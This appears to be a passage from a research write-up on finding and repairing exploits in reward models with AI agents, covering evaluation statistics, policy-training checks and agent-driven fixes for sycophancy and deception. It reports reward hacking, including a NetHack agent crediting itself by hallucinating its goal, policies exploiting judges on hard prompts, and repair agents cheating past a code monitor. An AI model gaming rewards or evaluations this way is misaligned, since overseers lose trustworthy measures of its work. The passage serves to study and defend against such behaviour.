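The next search has to take the repair into account. A new agent would receive the repaired weights, a description of what changed and the exploits that used to work. A second agent, running on a different language model, would get only the original library, in case knowing the old exploits narrows the search. Both would have at least the original budget. The most useful measurement is the compute each agent needs to find its first confirmed exploit, because the number of exploits reported depends heavily on the judge.

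A stronger search may find an exploit that weaker ones missed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an example from NetHack, a computer game with complex rules. Klissarov and colleagues trained game-playing agents on rewards from a model that imitated a language model's judgments of progress. One agent earned credit for reaching its goal by taking a drug in the game and hallucinating that it was there. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had never found this exploit. The researchers suspect that the new rewards led their agent to explore more deeply.

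The accuracy check has the same purpose as the honest solver in a hacker–fixer loop, and it needs a large test set because a small one can miss large drops in score. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the repaired model's confidence interval on a test of general ability fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten of their repaired models passed, although instruction-following got worse in every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

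A developer can make the check more sensitive by testing the original and repaired reward models on the same pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 2,000 pairs and the repair changes the verdict on 5% of them. The 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy is then

1.96 × √(0.05 / 2,000) ≈ 0.01

or one percentage point. The developer should decide beforehand how large a drop is acceptable, and reject the repair unless the result rules out a larger one. Separate figures for each type of prompt are also necessary, because a small average drop can hide a large one on a particular topic.

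A reward model that passes these tests still needs to be tested in policy training. Lamparth and colleagues propose training policies from at least two unrelated starting models and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as the gold reward. The runs should continue well past the usual stopping point. The gold reward should come from people or from a judge that was not used in the search, since the repaired reward model may have learned the first judge's mistakes.

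To measure what the search contributed, researchers need to compare the repaired reward model with one retrained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. In a hypothetical example, the gold reward peaks at step 300 with the original reward model, at step 400 with the model retrained on ordinary data, and at step 700 with the repaired model. The search then accounts for 300 of the 400 extra steps. If retraining on ordinary data had also moved the peak to step 700, the search would have added nothing, no matter how many exploits it found.

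This training run should include difficult prompts. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited the judge only on hard problems, even though some patterns had high exposure on easy ones. They trained with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. An accepted exploit on a hard problem may be the only rewarded response, so training reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as one on an easy problem, where several correct answers are also rewarded. Training only on easy prompts could therefore make a weak reward model seem robust.

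### Whether agents can also do the repair

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents could do more than find failures. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small language models to correct ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and hiding uncertainty. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator tested the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

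share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving only the easiest benchmark. The same formula would suit a reward model with several biases, where a repair that ignores one bias may lead the policy to exploit that one instead.

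For all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard also improved results on a benchmark the agents had no access to. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on almost all of the Petri audits. Agents that optimised for only one benchmark didn't find a method that generalised, so a repair agent for reward models should work from several kinds of failure at once.

The agents also did better than people. On deception, Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap, against 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The 28 researchers contributed a total of 30 ideas on seven of the problems and couldn't revise them after a test, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods.

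Cheating was uncommon under their safeguards. A monitor approved each method's code before training, and a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had only rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true rate may be higher, since HackBench suggests that monitors miss a good deal of cheating.

An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), gives some further support. It fine-tunes language models with little human involvement, and it reduced the rate of failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

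Both projects repaired language models, whose behaviour an evaluator can test directly. A repaired reward model ultimately has to be judged by how policies behave after training on it, which takes much longer to test. With 30-minute training runs, five agents could try about 150 methods in two days. If each method needed a ten-hour policy run, five agents with one processor each could finish at most 20 in the same time. They would have to choose most of their repairs using faster tests, such as accuracy on held-out exploits, and save the full policy run for the few most promising. But Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on a fixed set of responses can't determine how a repair will affect a policy.
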